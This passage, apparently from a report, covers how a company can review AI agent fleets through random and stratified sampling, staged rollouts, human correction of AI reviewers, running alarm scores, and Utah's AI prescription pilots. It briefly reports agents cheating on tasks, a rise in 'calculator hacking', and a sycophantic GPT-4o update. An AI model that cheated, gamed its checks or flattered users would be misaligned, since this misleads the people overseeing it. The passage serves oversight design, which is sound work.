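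Suppose a million sessions contain 10,000 faults, and AI reviewers catch all except the 800 in their shared blind spot. If people read 1,000 of the unflagged sessions at random and recognise every fault they see, they have about a 55% chance of finding at least one of the 800. Ten more AI reviewers with the same blind spot would find none. If people recognise only half of these faults, their chance falls to about 33%.

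As with other shared faults, a single case may be enough to expose the blind spot, if the faults it hides are common enough to appear in the sample.

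## How should reviews of a fleet be designed?

A company should choose which work to review based on what its agents run on and what they are doing, because copies of one model have no separate records worth comparing. It should also review more work after every change and always select some of it at random. These steps make a small review team much more useful, but they give little protection against rare or sudden faults.

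### What takes the place of the high-risk broker

A brokerage can focus its reviews on brokers who have broken rules before. Reviewers usually can't single out agents this way when they share a model, instructions and tools, because a mistake by one is evidence that the others are likely to make it too.

Agents differ instead in their model version, instructions, tools, type of task, and time since the last change. Each of these can matter a great deal. A single sentence in the instructions led many of Vaid's agents to cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed the Asynq task on every run. If a company labels every session with its model version, instructions, tools and task type, it can keep a history for each combination, much as a brokerage does for each broker.

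These histories are shorter than a broker's because a combination may exist for only a few weeks, and its replacement starts with no record. The old version's record can help predict how the new one will behave, but not reliably. Calculator hacking, for example, tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Some agents acquire individual histories because they keep notes or continue one long conversation. Within a long conversation, Vaid's agents tended to carry cheating over to new problems. When agents have individual histories, reviewers should also consider how long each has been running and what it has read.

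### Spreading the reviews

Reading one action from each of many agents avoids most of the loss from correlation, but it wastes time if reviewers must learn the background of every agent's work. Let $c_1$ be the time it takes to learn the background and $c_2$ the time it takes to read one action. Reading $m$ actions from an agent then takes $c_1+mc_2$ and provides $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent cases. The value of $m$ that gives the most information per minute is

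$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\times\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If the background takes four minutes, each action takes one, and the correlation is 0.1, the best number is six. A reviewer with 40 hours could do any of the following.

| Actions read from each agent | Agents | Actions read | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| 6 | 240 | 1,440 | 960 |
| 25 | 83 | 2,075 | 610 |

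With a correlation of 0.5, the best number falls to two. A company that doesn't know its correlation would do reasonably well with three or four.

Reviews should also cover many days. Suppose a team can read 3,000 actions in a 90-day quarter, and actions on the same day have a correlation of 0.01. If the team reads about 33 actions from each day, its sample predicts the long-run fault rate about as well as 2,270 independent actions would. If it reads all 3,000 from a single week, the sample is equivalent to about 570 independent actions, and the team learns nothing about versions the fleet used only in other weeks.

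In very long sessions, reviewers must also choose which steps to read. Emadi analyzes how to inspect processes in which people see the final result and want to know whether an early step was sound. Evidence about a step fades with every later step, so the hardest step to judge is the one furthest from the next checkpoint. Emadi proves that if the evidence fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced checkpoints make that hardest step as easy to judge as possible. Where the evidence fades faster, the checkpoints should be closer together.

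This is only a rough guide for reviewers, because Emadi writes about tracing a bad result to its cause, and many faults don't affect the final result. Emadi also warns that a 100-step process with 99% accuracy at each step is entirely correct only about 37% of the time, if the steps are independent. A company should therefore report the share of sessions with a fault as well as the share of actions with one.

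### Heavy review after a change

New combinations have no track record, so it makes sense to read a lot of their work at first and less as clean results accumulate. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), an article in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the state would let an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

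ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. In the first stage, two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. The company may move to the next stage only if physicians agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, no patient had a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing.

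Accounts differ on how often the later reviews happen. ABC News reports that physicians review second-stage cases at least weekly, whereas ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. If reviews are weekly rather than daily, a patient who should stop a treatment could keep using it for longer.

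These numbers of patients are enough to find common problems. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate is probably between 2% and 11%. By the rule of three, 500 patients without a serious adverse event would rule out a rate above 0.6%. That may be enough for acne creams, since the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments and doesn't handle severe cases or prescribe oral medication. It would be weak evidence of safety for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

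Another Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, reduces review separately for each drug class. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class and then a random sample of about 10%. A good record in one class therefore doesn't reduce review in another. A company could do the same for each type of task its agents perform.

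In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the renewal pilot, partly because they feared that the AI would authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight. State officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That was a good reason not to stop the first phase. Whether random sampling will be enough in the third phase depends on what the earlier phases reveal and how serious the remaining errors could be.

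Utah's stages count patients from the launch of the service. A company that changes its agents every two weeks would have to restart the count each time, or at least after every change that could plausibly alter the agents' behaviour. Nolla Health has less freedom to make changes, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval signed by all parties for any amendment to the pilot's plan, including its safety protocols.

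A fast fleet also needs a minimum length of time for each stage. At 100,000 actions an hour, the first 300 actions after a change take about 11 seconds. Reviewers who read only those would learn nothing about evening work or month-end invoices. They would do better to draw the 300 at random from the first hour, then more from the first day and the first week. Nolla Health requires at least four weeks for the first stage and eight for the second.

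### Releasing a change to part of the fleet

Even heavy review after a change can't stop the faults that occur while people are reading. Suppose a fleet takes 100,000 actions an hour and a new instruction makes 1% of them faulty. A reviewer who reads 300 random actions from the first hour has a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, but at one minute per action, the reading takes five hours. By then the fleet has run for six hours and taken 6,000 faulty actions.

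If the company first gives the new instruction to 1% of its agents, they take 1,000 actions in the first hour. The reviewer still reads 300 actions and has the same chance of finding the problem, but only about 60 faults occur in the six hours. This is probably the easiest way to limit the damage from a bad change, because it needs no extra reading.

The trial group has to do the same mix of work as the rest of the fleet. If the company tries a new version only on customers with the simplest needs, finding no faults is weak evidence about how it will perform for other customers. The trial agents should also write to separate files where possible. Otherwise, an agent on the old version could pick up a fault from the new one, and comparing the two groups would no longer be fair.

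Running both versions on the same days allows a comparison that a full release doesn't, because a day of unusually difficult work affects both groups. But the comparison needs many reviews. With 1,000 reviews of each version and true fault rates of 1% and 2%, the difference of one percentage point has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so reviewers would miss the doubling slightly more than half the time.

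Some problems don't appear in a small release. For example, a fault that depends on many agents using the same service at once may appear only when the whole fleet has the change. A trial also misses problems that nobody checks for. OpenAI let a small group of users try its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and they seemed to like it.

The company also doesn't control every change. A supplier may alter its invoice format, or a website may move a button, and the whole fleet encounters the change at once. Reviewers can watch for these changes, but the company can't introduce them gradually.

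### Reading more of the risky actions

Suppose a fleet takes a million actions in a month, and 10,000 of them are payments. A random sample of 1,000 actions would include only about ten payments. If payments matter most, reviewers could instead use stratified sampling, reading 800 payments and 200 other actions chosen at random within each group.

Suppose they find eight faults among the payments and none among the other actions. They read 800 of 10,000 payments, so each one represents 12.5, and eight faults imply about 100 in all the payments. In general, if $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting action $i$ and $y_i$ is its score, the estimated number of faults is

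$$\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

With only eight faults to go on, the true number of faulty payments could be anywhere from roughly 40 to 200.

The other 990,000 actions add nothing to the estimate because the 200 reviewed had no faults, but this is very weak evidence. By the rule of three, 200 clean reviews rule out only fault rates above 1.5%, so these actions could still contain nearly 15,000 faults (1.5% of 990,000) beyond the estimated 100. If the reviewers had found one fault among the 200, it would have represented 4,950 faults and raised the total estimate from 100 to 5,050.

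By comparison, a clean random sample of 1,000 actions from the whole fleet would have put an upper bound of about 3,000 on the fleet's faults. By concentrating on payments, the company learns much more about faulty payments but less about the total number of faults. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much more harm a faulty payment does than other faults.

A standard formula called Neyman allocation gives the best division of reviews. If group $g$ has $N_g$ actions, a fault rate of $p_g$ and an average loss of $L_g$ per fault, the most precise estimate of total losses comes from choosing

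$$n_g\propto N_gL_g\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)}$$

If 1% of payments and 0.1% of other actions are faulty, and all faults are equally costly, reviewers should read only about 30 payments and 970 other actions. Reading 800 payments is best if a faulty payment costs about 125 times as much as another fault. That ratio seems reasonable if most other faults are badly worded messages, but not if they include leaked customer records.

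The company has to guess these fault rates and losses before it starts, and it may also put actions in the wrong group. For example, it might class a change to a supplier's bank details as a file change rather than a payment. If the accounting software later sends $50,000 to the wrong account, the fault was in the low-risk group, where reviewers read only one action in 4,950. Reviewers should therefore regularly check the low-risk group for actions that belong elsewhere, and every action should keep some chance of selection.

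### Correcting an AI reviewer with human checks

An AI reviewer can label every session, and people can then check a random subset to estimate how often the labels are wrong. A common shortcut is to measure the reviewer's error rates once, on sessions people have already judged, and apply the same correction to every agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that this shortcut can fail badly if the reviewer's errors depend on what the agents did.

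Session length, for example, can affect how often AI judges recognise success. An earlier analysis examined three AI judges that decided whether agents had completed tasks on the web. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of sessions, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore look worse than it is, and a correction based mostly on short sessions wouldn't solve the problem.

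Their alternative uses human checks from the sessions the company actually wants to judge. They apply it to success rates, but it works equally well for faults. Let $m_i$ be the AI-based prediction of the chance that session $i$ is faulty, and $Y_i$ the human verdict, 1 or 0. Let $R_i$ be 1 if a person checks the session, which happens with a known probability $\varphi_i$, and 0 otherwise. The estimated fault rate is

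$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}(Y_i-m_i)\right]$$

The first term is the AI's estimate. The second adds the errors people found, scaled up to account for the sessions nobody checked.

For example, suppose an AI reviewer flags 200 of 10,000 sessions, and its verdicts are used directly as the predictions. People check a random 1,200 sessions (12%), including 24 of the flagged ones. They reject 4 of those flags and find 16 faults that the AI missed, so the AI's count was 12 too low in the checked sessions. Scaled up to all sessions, the undercount is $12/0.12 = 100$. The corrected total is 300 faults, a rate of 3% instead of 2%.

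The margin of error is about 70 faults. With only the 1,200 human checks, the margin would have been about 90, and reducing it to 70 would have taken about 1,900 checks. Even if the AI reviewer were useless, the estimate would still be right on average, because the human checks would correct the AI reviewer's errors. But it might be less precise than an estimate from the human checks alone.

Ameur and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 48 kinds of session. When they used 600 human-judged sessions to measure the AI judge's accuracy for each kind, the estimated success rate was off by an average of 18.8 percentage points, because many kinds had too few examples. With 4,800 sessions, the average error was still 7.7 points. When humans checked a random 12% of the sessions under study, the average error was about 2 points. The paper doesn't report how many sessions the 12% came from,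 so these results don't show which method needs fewer human checks.

They also tried a panel of three AI judges with no human checks. As the judges' mistakes became more dependent on one another, the average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. When humans checked 10% of sessions, the average error stayed below one point.

The simulations use partly artificial data, and Ameur and colleagues say that tests on real agents are still needed. Most fleets are also harder to assess because faults are rare. An error of 2 percentage points is small for a success rate near 50%, but it would make an estimate of a 0.1% fault rate almost worthless. A company should not treat 12% as a target either, because in a fleet with a million sessions it would mean 120,000 human checks, or 20,000 hours at ten minutes each.

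Reviewers could check more of the sessions where the AI reviewer's verdict is least certain, provided they record each session's probability of being selected. In one simulation with half a million sessions, this brought the variance within about 2% of the best possible, compared with about 8% for a uniform sample. The gain is so small that a company might prefer a uniform sample, which is simpler and doesn't rely on the AI reviewer's confidence, since the reviewer can be confidently wrong.

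### Checking the results every day

A manager who checks the fault rate every morning and acts when it seems too high has more than the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, because each check is another opportunity for one. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of up to 3,000 sessions and recalculated the ordinary 95% interval after each session. Every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the series.

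Statisticians have designed tests that remain valid however often people look. A simple one keeps a running score that starts at 1. To test whether the fault rate is above 1%, multiply the score by 3 for each faulty session and by $0.97/0.99$, or about 0.98, for each clean one. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

$$0.01\times3+0.99\times\frac{0.97}{0.99}=1$$

so the score has no tendency to grow, and at lower rates it tends to shrink. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the first 100 reviews contain five faults, the score is about 35, and the manager can stop the agents without waiting for a planned end date. With four faults it is about 11, so the reviews continue.

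Ameur and colleagues use a more elaborate version that gives a range for the rate instead of a yes or no. In 99.5% of their simulated series, the range contained the true rate at every look. This range is wider than the ordinary one, so reviewers need more data to reach the same precision.

A long run of good results makes the simple score slow to react. After 1,000 reviews with ten faults, it has fallen to about 0.0001, and it would take at least 12 more faults to raise it to the alarm threshold of 20. The company should therefore start a new score for each release. Each score has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so with 20 releases a year, the company could average up to one false alarm a year. Raising the threshold to 400 would keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5%, but real problems would take longer to detect.

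The interval that Ameur and colleagues use assumes one unchanging agent and independent tasks, which rarely describes a fleet for long. The simple score needs fewer assumptions if reviewers choose sessions at random each day. It stays valid as long as no day's fault rate exceeds 1%, so an alarm is evidence that the rate was too high on at least one day. That is useful to a company worried about sudden failures, but the alarm doesn't estimate next month's rate.

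### Searching the records after a find

When reviewers confirm a fault, they should search all sessions for it instead of continuing to sample them. Suppose a reviewer finds that an agent paid a British invoice on the wrong day because it read 03/04 as March 4. The company can search every session for British invoices where both the day and the month are 12 or lower. If the search returns 6,000 sessions, reviewers can read a random 200. If 150 of those contain the error, about 4,500 of the 6,000 probably do, and a program can recalculate the dates to find which ones.

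The first description of a fault is often too narrow, so reviewers should also read some sessions just outside the pattern. For example, if agents misread dates on one country's invoices because the day comes first, they may also misread Irish and Australian invoices, which use the same order. If reviewers find the same error there, they can widen the search.

The dates of the cases also help identify the cause. If the errors begin right after a release, the release is the likely cause, and the company can look for its other effects. If they go back to the first day of the records, the fault may be in the model itself. The earliest case also shows how long the fault went undetected, which is the best evidence a company can get of its detection lag.

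Reviewers must leave cases found by a search out of their estimate of the fleet's overall fault rate. If they added 4,500 known errors to a random sample of 1,000 sessions, the resulting rate would be meaningless. But the search pattern can become a permanent check on later work, including work by new versions.

A search can only use what the company stored. If it didn't record which instructions each agent had, nobody can list the sessions that used faulty ones. Faults of judgement are also harder to search for than dates. Messages that mislead customers follow no simple pattern, so an AI reviewer would have to check every session against a description of the fault, and people would then have to check a sample of its verdicts. Sometimes the search will find no other cases because the first was unique.

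### Running more than one model

All these designs are meant to find shared faults sooner. A company could also make faults less widely shared by running its fleet on several models.

Suppose a model has a 3% chance on any day of failing in every session. If the whole fleet runs on it, the whole fleet fails on 3% of days. If half the agents run on a second, equally reliable model and the two fail independently, the whole fleet fails on only 0.09% of days, but only one half fails on about 5.8% of days. The average number of faults is the same. Using two models therefore replaces rare failures of the whole fleet with more frequent failures of half of it, which is worthwhile if the company can repair half of the fleet's work for a day but not all of it.

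It is too optimistic, though, to assume that the two halves fail independently. If one of the three percentage points comes from something both halves share, both fail on about 1% of days. Ghanem and Al-Bander note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that agents from two vendors still share a weak point if they reach their tools through the same software. A bad instruction that the company gives to both models would also affect the whole fleet. And systems with no common parts can still fail on the same cases, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

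Training another copy of the same model may not help either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses several simple classifiers trained on the same data. Some errors come from random choices during training, and repeated training runs can greatly reduce the chance that all the classifiers make these errors together. Other errors come from gaps in the data. If the data contain no examples of some rare group of qualified applicants, every classifier may reject them, however many are trained on the same data. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing this kind of joint failure requires more independent data.

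The theorems don't cover AI agents, but the distinction probably applies to them. A company that can't see its suppliers' training data will find it hard to tell which kind of error it has. But it can run both models on the same sample of its own tasks and count the tasks that both fail.

A second model has drawbacks too. If the company's best model has a fault rate of 1% and the second has 1.5%, dividing the work equally adds 2,500 faults per million actions. Staff have to write and test instructions for both models and review each one's updates. They have twice as many combinations of version, task and tool to cover, so each combination gets half as many reviews. Handing work from one model to another can also create faults, for example if one model records an order as 12 cases and the other reads it as 12 bottles.

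For most companies, a better first step is probably to keep the best model for the main work and use a different one as a reviewer and a reserve. If staff have recently tested the reserve on urgent work, the company can continue that work while it repairs the main fleet. Dividing the fleet between the two models makes more sense when it would be disastrous for all the agents to fail at once and the second model is nearly as good.

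### A review plan for one fleet

Consider a company whose 5,000 agents handle supplier invoices and customer messages. The agents all run on one model and complete 100,000 sessions a day, of which 2,000 involve large payments, deletions or changes to bank details. Ten reviewers each read 36 sessions a day, at ten minutes per session. Automatic limits already cap total payments and delay deletions.

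| Sessions read per day | How the company chooses them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | At random from the 98,000 ordinary sessions | Estimate the fault rate and find unfamiliar faults |
| 100 | At random from the 2,000 high-risk sessions | Estimate and catch costly faults |
| 60 | Sessions that an AI reviewer on a different model flags | Catch faults that it recognises |
| 100 | Sessions on a new version, or matches from a search | Test changes and trace known faults |

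Reviewers judge the 200 random sessions before they see the AI reviewer's verdicts, and the company uses their judgements to correct the AI reviewer's estimate of the fault rate. In a 30-day month, people read 3,000 sessions from each random group. If they found no faults and the sessions were independent, the rule of three would give 95% upper limits of about 60 faulty sessions among the 60,000 high-risk ones and 2,940 among the 2.94 million ordinary ones.

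Every change first goes to a random 1% of the agents for three days. Reviewers read 300 of their 3,000 sessions and keep a running score. If the change makes 1% of sessions faulty, reviewers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, and only about 30 faults occur. A single fault leads to a search, and a score of 20 stops the release. If nothing serious appears, the change goes to 10% of the agents for a week, and reviewers read 700 more sessions. The change then goes to all agents, and reviewers continue to read 100 sessions a day from the new version for another week.

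This plan would still miss many faults. If agents mishandle a type of invoice that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, about 30 cases would occur each month, and the random sample of ordinary sessions would have about a 3% chance of including any of them. The AI reviewer might flag cases outside the sample, but only if it recognised the problem. The random sample of high-risk sessions would have a 95% chance of missing a single wrong change to a supplier's bank details.

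The plan would also be slow to stop a failure that began outside the company. If a large supplier changed its invoice format overnight and the agents then mishandled 5% of sessions, they would make 5,000 mistakes by the end of the day. The day's random sample would contain about five of them, but reviewers might not read those sessions until the next morning. And if agents routinely broke a rule that neither the reviewers nor the AI understood correctly, every reading in the table could find no fault.
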